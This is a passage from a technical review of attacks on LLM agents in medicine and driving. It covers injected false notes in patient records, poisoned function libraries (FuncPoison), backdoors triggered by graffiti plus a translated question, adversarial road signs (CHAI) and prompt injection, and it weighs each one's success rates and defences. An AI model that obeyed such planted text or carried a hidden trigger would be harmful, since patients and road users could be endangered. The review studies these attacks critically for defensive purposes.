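Sakib and colleagues put their attacks in the patient's record. They tested MDAgents and MedAgents, two systems in which several models take on clinical roles and discuss a case. Despite their names, these aren't LLM agents in the sense used here, because they don't use tools to act on their answers. The attacker adds one passage supporting a wrong answer to an exam question. The attack succeeds if a system that had answered correctly switches to that wrong answer.

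With Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 28.7% of cases for a single model, 26.8% for MDAgents and 21.7% for MedAgents. With Llama-3.3-70B, MDAgents did worse than the single model, at 60.9% against 52.2%. Discussion helps when agents have different information, but here they all read the same altered record.

Existing defences worked best against text that gave the model an explicit order. A note that instead attributed the wrong answer to a consensus of specialists succeeded against MDAgents in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even under the best existing defence for that attack. PromptArmor, a filter that searches for injected instructions, flagged none of MPIB's indirect attacks. A warning in the prompt lowered MDAgents' overall attack success rate from 26.8% to 18.7% with Qwen but made no difference with Llama. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes similar written rules for nine healthcare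 agents in use, including one to treat all tool output as untrusted. The Llama result is a reason not to rely on such rules alone.

When Sakib and colleagues asked a model to check a false passage it had just followed against the patient's symptoms and test results, it rejected the passage in 84–89% of cases. They built a defence that uses this ability. One model labels each sentence in the record as a finding or a judgement. If any judgement supports the system's answer, another model checks all the judgements against the findings alone. The defence deletes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

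This defence lowered attack success on the exam questions to 4–7%, and accuracy without an attack barely changed. An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times still succeeded in 27–35% of cases. The defence also treats all findings as true, so it wouldn't catch a false potassium reading.

The defence also sometimes deletes good advice. When Sakib and colleagues added a correct specialist note to the exam questions, MDAgents' accuracy with Qwen rose from 89% to 98% without the defence, but only to 93% with it. On a harder set, a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it. The checking model keeps only what it can confirm, so it is most likely to delete a specialist's opinion on the questions where the system most needs it.

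### An agent that writes hospital reports

Kearns tested an agent that uses tools to collect patient data, search a library of chest X-rays, run a Covid-19 image classifier and write a PDF report. In the original version, one agent had every tool, and the application assembled the agent's input from data that a user could alter in transit. Kearns redesigned it based on TRiSM (AI Trust, Risk and Security Management), a framework from the consultancy Gartner.

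The new version divides the work among four agents, each with only the data and tools it needs, and builds their inputs on the server. A screening program compares each report request with known injection phrases. A tool policy blocks any call to a tool that isn't on the agent's list, and a final check looks for unauthorised tool use.

In May and June 2026, Kearns ran 500 attacks on five small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The table covers the 200 that he ran on both versions. They arrived in either a free-text field of the patient's hospital record or a retrieved X-ray record.

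| Attacker's goal | Attacks | Successes, original | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a free-text field | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Change the diagnosis through an X-ray record | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Make the agent misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report | 25 | 10 | 0 |

The redesign almost eliminated attacks that needed something beyond the report, and none of the three remaining leaks contained patient records. However, the redesign did very little against a false diagnosis in a free-text field. The reporting agent is supposed to read these fields and state a diagnosis, so restricting its tools doesn't prevent this attack. Two false physician's notes succeeded against all five models in both versions.

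Kearns can attribute only part of the improvement to particular controls. The redesign stopped 43 previously successful attacks, although five others worked only on the new version. Screening accounts for at most six of the 43, and the tool policy for another six. The remaining 31 may have failed because of the other controls or because results vary between runs, since Kearns ran each attack only once per model and version. Building the input on the server also closed a third route, in which a user alters the request in transit. That attack had worked 59% of the time on the original, and Kearns didn't run it on the redesign because the route no longer existed.

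He measured usefulness only for the redesign as a whole. The share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, and screening rejected no legitimate requests. The main drawback was that the typical report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and type of report. For four of the five models, the price per report rose by no more than 20%.

These figures need independent confirmation. Kearns wrote both the attacks and the screening rules, scored the results alone, and sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results. Outsiders cannot currently check the figures because he has not released the test set, though he may share it with verified researchers.

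His score also measures whether the model follows the hidden instructions, regardless of clinical harm, so revealing a list of tools counts as much as reversing a Covid-19 diagnosis. He suggests, but hasn't tested, protecting the diagnosis by copying the image classifier's result straight into the report, so that the language model can't change it, and flagging any text that disagrees with it.

### Agents that can write orders and messages

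None of the tests above has an agent place a medical order or send a patient a message. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker could use unchecked model output to trigger an unapproved procedure, but its risk ratings are estimates, not measurements.

Most benchmarks that allow such actions do not include an attacker. In PhysicianBench, from Liu and colleagues, agents can prescribe drugs, make referrals and appointments, and write to patients. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) reuses its tasks and adds scores for how the agent reaches its result, including whether it completed each required action.

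*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) comes closer to a security test. It plants faults in the actions of agents on MedAgentBench and tests whether a judge model detects them. Because the researchers introduce the faults themselves, the study tests whether a hospital could catch a bad order but doesn't test whether a hidden instruction could cause one. They also had to add 15 medication tasks because only three of the original 300 tasks required a drug order.

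*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates attacks on agents that can act in 14 fields of work, using copies of systems such as Gmail and PayPal. It describes attacks in which planted text leads an agent to send confidential data to the attacker, delete a user's files or transfer money, but none of these involves a medical order. Across all 14 fields, attacks through tools and packaged instructions succeeded more often than attacks through the data an agent reads, so the success rate for one route is a poor estimate of the rate for the other.

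DTap decides whether an attack has worked by checking what changed in the simulated systems. A test of medical orders would need the same kind of check because the agent's reply can be misleading. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits frequently carried out a harmful action before refusing it.

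## Driving agents and the poisoning of their function library

Researchers attacking driving agents have more than once targeted Agent-Driver, much as those attacking records agents have targeted EHRAgent. *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presented Agent-Driver as an alternative to the usual self-driving software, which detects everything around the car, predicts how it will move and then plans a path. Agent-Driver uses ordinary neural networks for detection and prediction. A language model, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, chooses what information to request from those networks and how to use it.

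### From sensor readings to a path

The model first receives the car's speed, acceleration and steering, its path over the last two seconds, and a goal such as going forward. The software then prompts it to decide whether it needs to detect objects. If the model answers yes, the software lists the detection functions with short descriptions, the model chooses one, and the software runs it and returns the result as text. The process repeats for predicted movements, for whether a spot will be occupied at a given moment, and for the map. The library holds more than 20 functions. In one published scene, the returned text describes a pedestrian about 19 metres ahead, crossing from right to left.

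The agent then searches a memory of about 23,000 driving experiences, each of which pairs a recorded situation with the path a human driver took. Each experience i gets a score:

sᵢ = λₑ(e · eᵢ) + λ₉(g · gᵢ) + λₕ(h · hᵢ)

Here e is the car's current motion, g is its goal, h is its recent path, and the λ values are weights. The sum excludes pedestrians and other cars, which count only in a second step, when the language model reads the descriptions of the highest-scoring experiences and picks the one most like the present scene. The agent also loads a short list of traffic rules written in plain text.

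In the reasoning stage, the model identifies the important objects and what might happen. In this scene, the car may hit the pedestrian if it keeps its speed. The model then makes a general plan to go forward while slowing down. A second copy of GPT-3.5, trained further on human driving, turns the plan into six points for the car to reach, one every half second over the next three seconds. The last point is 13 metres ahead, well short of the pedestrian.

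Finally, a collision check tests whether the path comes too close to anything. If it does, an ordinary optimisation program looks for the path τ with the lowest cost

C(τ) = λ₁‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂F(τ)

where τ̂ is the path the model wrote and F grows as the path nears an obstacle. The program therefore moves the path away from obstacles while changing it as little as possible. In a version trained on a tenth of the data, this check lowered the average collision rate from 0.35% to 0.23%. But the check is one of the functions in the library, so an attacker who can alter the library may be able to alter the check as well.

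The other parts contributed less. Without the collision check, removing the memory of past experiences raised the rate from 0.35% to 0.42%, and giving the model all the sensor results instead of letting it choose functions raised it to 0.40%. With 6,019 test cases, those increases amount to about four and three cases, respectively.

Mao and colleagues could not measure how long the agent takes to plan, because GPT-3.5 ran on OpenAI's servers. They leave open whether the agent is fast enough for a real car.

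### nuScenes and its two usual measures

The test cases come from *nuScenes*, a dataset of drives that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded in Boston and Singapore. They used two small electric cars, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, favouring busy intersections, roadworks and people crossing where they shouldn't. Annotators then marked the vehicles, pedestrians and other objects in frames half a second apart.

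Path error is the distance in metres between the planned point (x̂ₜ, ŷₜ) and the point the human driver reached at the same moment:

L2ₜ = √((x̂ₜ − xₜ)² + (ŷₜ − yₜ)²)

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) explains that researchers calculate the collision rate by placing a box the size of the car at each planned point and checking whether it overlaps the box around any recorded object.

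Two conventions for measuring path error and collision rate give quite different numbers for the same paths. The first takes the errors at exactly one, two and three seconds, and gives Agent-Driver an average error of 0.74 metres and a collision rate of 0.21%. The second averages over all the points up to each of those times, and gives 0.37 metres and 0.09%. The first also counts only collisions with vehicles, so a path straight through a pedestrian would not raise the collision rate.

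Errors have fallen since then. *DriveAgent-R1* (2025) reports an average error of 0.28 metres on nuScenes for a newer vision-language model, although such averages are comparable only if both studies calculate them the same way.

### What a recording cannot show

In these tests, the car's planned path doesn't change the scene. If Agent-Driver plans a path that drifts half a metre toward the kerb, the next test case still starts from where the human driver was, so the drift never builds up. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and recovery from mistakes as things such tests can't measure.

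Other road users don't react either. If the agent stops for no reason, the car behind keeps moving as it did in the recording, so the test may count a collision that the other driver would have avoided by braking. The test can also miss a crash that would have happened a second after the planned path ends. It treats the human driver's path as the only correct one, so leaving more room than the human did when passing a parked van counts as an error.

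A low path error may not show that a model is using its cameras. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight. They built a small network that received only the car's own motion and a driving command, and its average path error was 0.35 metres, slightly better than Agent-Driver's 0.37. The comparison seems fair, since both papers report the same error for VAD, another driving model. When they fed VAD blank images, its planning got only a little worse, but a false speed reading made its paths wildly impractical. The usual measures also barely penalise a path that leaves the road.

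Mao and colleagues checked their own agent for this weakness, again with a tenth of the training data. A version given only the car's motion had an average error of 0.93 metres and a collision rate of 0.32%, against 0.80 metres and 0.23% for the full agent. The agent therefore benefits from information about its surroundings, but can achieve much of its score without it. Newer benchmarks still have this problem. *Driving on Memory* (2026) tested how well a model can score using stored information about fixed surroundings, and found that most of the gain on one benchmark, NAVSIM, came with the first retrieved memory.

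A simulator avoids some of these limits because other cars can respond. Mao and colleagues ran Agent-Driver on ten short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. It completed 91.4% of the route distance on average, the most of any method they compared. Its driving score, which penalises collisions and traffic offences, was 57.3. They call this on a par with earlier work, although VAD scored 64.3. The reported results for the attack on the function library, however, come only from recordings.

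### How a description can steer the agent

The language model receives only a function's name and description, not its code, and in Agent-Driver some descriptions already contain instructions. The description of the function that returns every object in the scene includes the instruction "Always avoid using this function if there are other choices." The developers want the model to follow this instruction, but if an attacker adds another, nothing in the text indicates that someone else wrote it.

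*FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) exploits this by adding a harmful function to the library. The function's description includes an example call to it, written in the format the model must use for its own reply, and the model copies this demonstration. On Agent-Driver, the model called a function 18.3% of the time when its description was ordinary, 34.5% when the description made a misleading claim about the scene, and 98% when it included the example call.

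The attack success rates for the three styles of description were 15.5%, 32.8% and 86.3%. Long and Li also report a rate of 15.5% for Agent-Driver with no attack, so the function with the ordinary description was probably harmless. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much damage a harmful function with an ordinary description could do.

*Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (2026) tests a related attack on general-purpose agents. The attack appends text to every tool's description to make the model call one malicious function, and it too assumes that the attacker can edit the tool list.

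In Long and Li's threat model, which they present as limited access, the attacker can add functions or change descriptions but can't access the model's weights or system prompt. However, the false data comes from what the harmful function returns, so the attacker must also supply its code. An attacker who can do that might instead rewrite a function the agent already relies on, such as the one that finds the vehicle ahead, and wouldn't need to trick the model. The trick is most useful to an outsider who can add a new function but can't change the existing ones.

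### From one agent to the next

Long and Li treat Agent-Driver's stages as four separate agents, for perception, memory, reasoning and planning. Only the perception agent calls functions, and none of the later agents checks the sensors again. If a harmful function falsely reports that the road is clear, the perception agent passes that on to the memory and planning agents. The memory agent is then likely to pick a past experience with an empty road, and the reasoning agent has no pedestrian to consider. When the planner writes a path, it has several texts that agree with one another, all based on the same false reading.

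Long and Li tested whether the route matters by sending the false reading straight to the planner in one version of the attack, through the memory agent in another, and through both memory and reasoning in a third. The direct version succeeded more often when a small departure from the human path counted as success, but its success rate dropped sharply once the required departure passed 10 metres. The two indirect versions still succeeded in roughly 30–40% of cases when the required departure was more than 20 metres. Long and Li suggest that the agents in between reinforce the false reading as they reinterpret it, but they don't test this explanation.

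*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) found the same kind of spread in a separate case study, in which a personal assistant running on Llama 3.1 passes the driver's wishes to a second agent that sets the car's speed. The researchers put one false entry in the assistant's memory, saying that a minor fault required the car to stay below about 45 km/h. Across eight situations, target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. A safety check approved all the lower speeds because it tested only whether a speed was physically safe, even though 40 km/h might be unsafe on a motorway.

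### What FuncPoison did to the planned paths

Long and Li count an attack as successful if any point on the agent's path is further from the human path than a chosen distance, or if the agent's path hits something. The table gives their results for Agent-Driver with GPT-3.5 at distances of 3 and 6 metres.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Path error | Collision rate | Success, 3 m | Success, 6 m |
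|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.46 m | 0.25% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| GCG | Text added to the model's input | 1.85 m | 0.35% | 18.5% | 5.6% |
| AutoDAN | Text wrapped around the input | 3.21 m | 1.73% | 55.6% | 17.3% |
| CPA | Training examples | 3.35 m | 1.70% | 56.8% | 20.7% |
| Bad Chain | Steps in the model's reasoning | 2.77 m | 0.83% | 43.2% | 23.4% |
| AgentPoison | Records in memory | 8.47 m | 3.56% | 80.6% | 50.6% |
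| FuncPoison | The function library | 10.52 m | 4.58% | 86.3% | 82.3% |

The results at 6 metres are more informative, because at 3 metres Agent-Driver counts as successfully attacked in nearly one case in six even without an attack. They also separate FuncPoison more clearly from *AgentPoison* (2024). The other comparisons are less informative. GCG, for example, is a method for getting chat models past their safety training, so there is little reason to expect it to be the best way to change a car's path.

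The second system was AgentThink. *AgentThink* (2025) describes a single vision-language model that learns when to call tools, and evaluates it mainly on its reasoning about driving scenes. Long and Li rebuilt it as a chain of agents that alternate between thinking and calling functions, using a model they do not name. FuncPoison raised the rebuilt system's path error from 1.57 to 9.86 metres and its collision rate from 0.31% to 3.57%, with success rates of 84.2% and 79.5% at the two distances. The published system may behave differently.

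At most about one success in 19 on Agent-Driver involved a collision. The collision rate rose eighteenfold, but more than 95% of the attacked paths still hit nothing in the recording. The other successes were paths that ended up far from the human one, and the measure doesn't record in which direction. The cars that recorded nuScenes averaged 16 km/h, or about 13 metres in three seconds. A planner that left such a car standing still would miss the human path by about 13 metres and count as a success at either distance. An unexpected stop can be dangerous, but it's a different danger from driving into a pedestrian whom the agent failed to report.

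### Defences that only change the wording

Long and Li tried eight defences against the direct version of the attack, all at the 3-metre distance. Paraphrasing the prompts left the attack's success rate at 86.3%, and marking off parts of the prompt with separators lowered it to 85.8%. The rate was 86.0% when trusted instructions were repeated around the user's input and 85.2% when safe entries were added to memory. These failures are unsurprising because the harmful text isn't in the user's input or in memory.

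A warning with examples of injected text did slightly better, with an attack success rate of 81.0%. Safety rules in each agent's prompt lowered the rate to 79.0%, and instructions restricting the model's behaviour lowered it to 78.7%. Another method marks the output of tools so that the model won't mistake it for instructions. Long and Li call this the strongest defence, but at 84.3% it did worse than the other three. They then tested it together with the safety rules against an indirect attack, which still succeeded more than half the time at distances up to 15 metres.

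All eight defences change what the agents read, and none checks the library. Long and Li conclude that developers need ways to verify where a function came from and what it does, but they don't build one. A simple measure would be to fix in advance which functions the agent calls in each situation, so that no description could influence the choice. Results from Mao and colleagues give a rough idea of the drawbacks. Without function selection, the model had to read about twice as much text, and the collision rate rose by 0.05 points. Fixed calls would stop the agent from choosing an added function, but not from calling a tampered version of one already on the list. To detect tampering, the car could compare the path with a second reading of its sensors that doesn't pass through the library.

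### Could an attacker reach a car's library?

Long and Li describe a scenario in which someone compromises an outside source of tools, and they call it a realistic software supply chain risk. They give no example from a vehicle, and how realistic the risk is depends on how the car gets its software.

A manufacturer can sign software with a secret key, and the car can refuse to run anything without a valid signature. If the signature covers the whole function library, including the descriptions, an attacker can't alter an entry on its way to the car or in the car's storage without the car detecting the change. A developer could easily leave the descriptions unsigned, because they are plain text and might be kept in a settings file or fetched from a server.

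As with Sharma's signed memory for records agents, a valid signature doesn't mean the contents are harmless. An employee or supplier could add a malicious function before the manufacturer signs the release, and every car would then accept it as genuine.

Even if an attacker got that far, a routine test on recorded drives before release would almost certainly reveal that something was wrong. Long and Li don't discuss this obstacle. FuncPoison has no backdoor trigger, the agent calls the harmful function almost every time, and its average path error grows sevenfold. When Long and Li call the attack stealthy, they mean that it gets past defences that look for suspicious text. To survive testing, the function would have to behave normally until a later signal or date, and they did not test such a function. A reviewer could also read every description in a library of 20 or 30 functions in a few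 minutes.

The attack is therefore hard against a library that the manufacturer signs as a whole, tests and installs on the car. It becomes much more plausible if the agent loads outside tools at runtime, because those tools can change after testing. General-purpose agents already load tools this way. *Trojan Horse* (2026) cites MCPTox, a benchmark that tests poisoned tools on 45 real servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A car that took its parking or charging functions from such servers would face the same risk, and the safest design would isolate those functions from steering and braking.

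### Language models in cars and in research

Agent-Driver's design is still used in research. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (September 2026) describes an agent with a layered memory and a library of 27 functions, 20 of which it used in the reported experiments. These functions detect objects, estimate distances, forecast movements and query maps, much as Agent-Driver's do.

Carmakers have taken an interest in a different design, the vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces driving actions itself, without a separate planner. According to *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026), industrial systems are moving in this direction, and the electric car maker Xiaomi EV has introduced ORION, a framework that covers driving from sensor input to the planned path. Introducing a framework does not mean that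 cars on sale use it, and the same paper notes that researchers have paid much less attention to running such models efficiently on a car's limited hardware. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists reliability in rare situations and trustworthy safety tests among the unsolved problems.

FuncPoison would not work on a model of this kind if it calls no tools, because the model never chooses a tool from a list of descriptions. It is less clear whether attacks on memory would work. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) gives such a model a memory made up of its own notes from the last few seconds, for example that it stopped for a red light. An attacker can't plant a record there in advance, as they could among Agent-Driver's 23,000 stored experiences. They would have to make the model write a false note during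 the drive, most likely by putting something in front of its cameras.

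## Attacks on driving models through camera images and prompts

Even a driving model that calls no tools and stores no records of past drives takes in images and text, and an attacker can tamper with either. The attacker can plant a backdoor during training that something in the street later triggers, put up a sign that the model reads as an instruction, or insert text into the prompt that the car's software sends to the model. Researchers have tried all three attacks on vision-language models, mostly with recorded or simulated scenes and occasionally with small robot vehicles.

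### Graffiti and a question in another language

In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined a visual trigger with a linguistic one. They used an image generator to add graffiti to building walls in nuScenes street scenes, and translated each scene's question, for example from English into Chinese. Each poisoned training example pairs the graffiti and the translated question with an answer containing text the attacker chose. After training on clean and poisoned examples, the model should give that answer only when both triggers are present.

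The target was DriveVLM, a small model tested in versions with 235 million and 769 million parameters. It answers questions about driving scenes and doesn't plan a path, unlike the better-known driving planner of the same name. The table shows the attack success rate for different shares of poisoned training data, including runs with only one of the triggers.

| Trigger | 235M model: 2.5%, 5%, 10% poisoned | 769M model: 2.5%, 5%, 10% poisoned |
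|---|---|---|
| Graffiti alone | 10%, 15%, 65% | 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Translated question alone | 60%, 95%, 100% | 95%, 90%, 100% |
| Both | 75%, 85%, 100% | 75%, 95%, 100% |

The paper's abstract reports a 90% success rate for 10% poisoning, but 90% is the larger model's average over all three poisoning shares. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test with only 20 triggered questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

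The translated question clearly accounts for most of the attack's effect, but someone who paints a wall usually can't choose the language in which the car's software queries its model. If the software always uses English, the combined trigger never occurs. If the owner uses Chinese, the translated question is present on every trip, and the backdoor should open only when the graffiti appears too. Wang and colleagues report false positives of at most 0.56%, but they measured these on clean samples, so the figure doesn't show how often a translated question alone would set off a model trained on both triggers.

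On clean inputs, the smaller model's BLEU-1 score, which counts words shared with a reference answer, rose from 62.0 to 65.5 at 10% poisoning. Two other measures of similarity to the reference answers fell, ROUGE-L from 72.0 to 70.1 and CIDEr from 3.20 to 3.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor improves the model and attribute this to regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The lower ROUGE-L and CIDEr scores count against that conclusion. The BLEU-1 gain may also have little to do with these triggers, because three older backdoor attacks raised the smaller model's score at every poisoning share. Changes this small would still give a developer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

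*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier backdoor that needs only a physical object in the scene to trigger it, and tests it on nuScenes and real-world images. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a video world model, which predicts what the car's camera will see next. A separate module plans the car's path from that prediction, so if the backdoor removes a pedestrian from the predicted future, the module plans as if the pedestrian were not there.

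### Signs written for the model

Attacks that use signs don't require access to the model's training. In *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs that make a model issue a command the attacker chooses. This is an indirect prompt injection, like the false guideline in a referral letter, except that the text arrives through a camera. They assume the attacker knows the model's system prompt and can query the same model beforehand, but can't inspect its weights or touch the car.

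The attack starts with a second language model, which proposes short phrases, tries them on several images of the scene and uses the results to propose better ones. This produces a list of up to ten phrases. A search program then chooses the phrase, letter colour and background colour together, looking for the sign design π that works on the most images:

max over π of Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

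Here g adds the sign to image Iᵢ, f is the driving model with prompt p, and yᵢ is the command the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 if the model gives that command and 0 otherwise. The program tries designs from across the range, keeps the best, and samples more often near them. Because one sign has to work on many images, the attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the camera will see.

Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on DriveLM, an agent that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera views and then asks it for an action. They used images from nuScenes, and they also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car that had another robot parked in front of it. The table shows how often the model output the attacker's command. The nuScenes figures are for images not used in the search.

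| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still images from nuScenes | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL gave the attacker's command on a third of the nuScenes images even when they contained no sign, so the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o's results are much clearer. In one robot car test, GPT-4o mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision in its written reasoning, but still concluded that the sign suggested it was safe to proceed.

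The robot car tests involved real paper, changing light and a real lens, but the attack success rates count commands given in response to photographs. Burbano and colleagues say that an attack succeeds if the command makes the car drive into the obstacle, but they don't report how many collisions occurred. They did record where a simulated drone landed when it had to choose a roof for an emergency landing. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the one covered in debris in 92% of runs with a sign.

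The comparison runs in *CHAI* contained no sign, so some of the effect could come from having any writing in view. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a study of robot arms, controls for this by putting a friendly but irrelevant note in the same place as its 20 attack notes. *CHAI* gives indirect evidence that the wording matters. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with optimised colours but a phrase from an older method worked 6.3% of the time. Signs with phrases from the new list in plain colours worked 25.5% of the time, and optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%.

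### Distance, size and a chosen destination

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who can't query the system and doesn't know what its user will ask. The attacker knows only the model's name and puts it on the sign, because models followed instructions more reliably when addressed by name. With printed signs and a camera-equipped ground vehicle, the attack worked 80–98% of the time on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attack counted as successful if a target word appeared in the model's reply, so a reply that quoted the sign and rejected it would count, and the vehicle didn't have to move.

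The sign has to take up a good part of the picture. In a simulated city, the attack on GPT-4o worked 92% of the time when the sign filled 13% of the image, 84% at 5% and only 8% at 3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 72% at the largest size to zero at 5%. A rough calculation shows what this means on a road. A widescreen camera with a 70° horizontal view takes in about 1.1d² square metres at a distance of d metres, so a sign of area A fills this share of the image:

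share ≈ A / (1.1 d²)

A sign of one square metre fills 5% of the camera image only within about 4 metres, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second. An 18-square-metre billboard fills the same share at 18 metres. These signs would therefore work best against slow or waiting cars, such as those at a pedestrian crossing. Newer models, or software that enlarges parts of the image, could probably read smaller text.

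Outdoor conditions also make the attack harder. *Extended to Reality* (2026) reports tests with text written on real objects, such as a whiteboard, in 216 photographed frames. The attack succeeded in 55.8% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 52.3% with Gemini-2.0-Flash, but in only 43.3–50.3% of outdoor cases. A person placed the objects following a model's directions, and no vehicle drove past them.

Some attacks through the camera don't issue a command in words. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) uses text in the scene to make a model reason for longer and answer late. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres for every second of delay. *Beyond Crash* (2026) uses computer-designed patterns shown on the back of an attacker's vehicle to lead the car behind to a destination the attacker chooses. Its tests run in a simulator where the victim's movements change what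 it sees next, and on a small physical car. That makes it the most direct test here of whether an attacker can control a route. However, the patterns contain no readable instruction, and the physical car runs TCP, a driving network that doesn't use language.

### Why a car can't ignore all writing

A driving model that disregarded all text in the scene would avoid following malicious signs, but it would also miss legitimate ones, such as a sign telling drivers to turn right because the road ahead is blocked. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem trust boundary confusion in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* The image doesn't reliably show who wrote a sign or whether that person had authority over traffic.

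They tested seven models, mainly on image editing and household tasks, with both useful and misleading text in the picture. Without a defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text but only 3.7% of the useful text, while GPT-4o followed 8.0% of the misleading text and 65.0% of the useful text. GPT-5 could read the words well, so it seems to resist misleading text by leaving nearly all text out of its plan. A driving model that did the same would ignore fake signs but also miss real road closures.

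These rates are far lower than those in *CHAI*, and differences between the tests could explain much of the gap. Chang and colleagues used plain text in a corner of the image and gave each model an explicit user instruction that the text had to override. They object that *CHAI* only asks what the vehicle should do, so the text has no user instruction to override. This objection is weaker for driving, because a passenger who asks to go to the station hasn't told the car whether to brake for the people in front of it, and the model has to decide that from the scene.

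Their own defence splits the decision among three agents. One lists the instructions visible in the scene, another judges whether they should affect the task, and the last makes the plan. With this defence, GPT-5 followed 97.0% of the useful text and still none of the misleading text. A small open model, DeepSeek-VL-7B, followed only 38.0% of the useful text. The extra steps would also take time, and a moving car may need a decision sooner.

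### Text added to the prompt

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi et al., 2025) tested attacks that insert text into the model's prompt without going through the camera. The attacker would need access to the prompt, such as through a compromised cloud service, a voice interface or a third-party navigation app. The paper's benchmark, RoboDriveBench, uses 5,689 frames from 250 nuScenes scenes, and each model must output a path for the next three seconds.

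The benchmark corrupts the inputs in 11 ways. Six affect the sensors: darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur. The other five affect the prompt: altered characters, missing words, commands from the driver, conversation in the cabin and a malicious injection. Liao and colleagues built a model, RoboDriveVLM, that combines cameras with lidar and radar. They compared it with two other language-based planners, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, which they rebuilt on the same underlying model, LLaVA-Interleave.

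The usual averages for path error and collisions leave out any frame in which the model fails to write a usable path. Liao and colleagues therefore added a penalty for invalid outputs:

MCL2 = (path error with corruption / path error without) × (1 + invalid outputs / frames)

MCC applies the same formula to collision rates. A score of 100% means no change from clean inputs. The table shows the effect of the malicious injection.

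| Model | Path error, clean → injected | Invalid outputs (of 5,689) | MCL2 | Collision rate, clean → injected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM, rebuilt | 0.69 → 0.92 m | 673 | 148% | 0.29% → 0.22% | 83% |
| OpenEMMA, rebuilt | 0.95 → 1.10 m | 2,490 | 164% | 0.58% → 0.60% | 147% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 → 0.44 m | 2,784 | 153% | 0.18% → 0.27% | 220% |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.39 → 0.40 m | 2,916 | 151% | 0.14% → 0.10% | 101% |
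| RoboDriveVLM, adapted | 0.39 → 0.39 m | 32 | 100% | 0.14% → 0.12% | 84% |

RoboDriveVLM failed to produce a valid path in more than half of the frames, but its average error barely changed. The new measures only partly correct this mismatch. DriveVLM's MCC of 83% makes it look safer under attack, because failed frames can't register a collision and the penalty can at most double a score. The number of invalid outputs is a better measure of the damage than either ratio.

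The injection tells the model to ignore everything else and reply with a meaningless word. That reply contains no coordinates, so the result shows that the attacker can interrupt planning, but not that they can choose where the car goes. Steering the car into a pedestrian would be harder than producing one fixed word, because the model would have to produce a valid path that suits the scene and keep producing similar paths as the car moved. Still, a model that abandons its task for a nonsense reply might also obey a more specific instruction. *AttackVLA* (2025) makes the same distinction for robots. It describes earlier attacks on models that produce actions as causing undirected failures or freezing, and proposes a backdoor for a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker.

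The test with driver commands addresses control more directly. Liao and colleagues added more than 50 commands to the prompts, some harmless and some dangerous, such as running a red light. RoboDriveVLM's path error rose only from 0.39 to 0.43 metres, while its collision rate rose from 0.14% to 0.23%, or from about 8 frames to 13. Liao and colleagues describe most models as robust to these commands. But they average the results over harmless and dangerous commands together and don't measure how often a model carried out the command it received, so a few paths that followed dangerous commands could go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary ones.

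The adapted version in the table's last row trains briefly on 32 test samples before the evaluation, treating its most confident output as the correct answer. This cut invalid outputs from 2,916 to 32. However, the malicious injection is always the same sentence, and the adaptation uses part of the corrupted test data. An attacker who worded the instruction differently might do much better.

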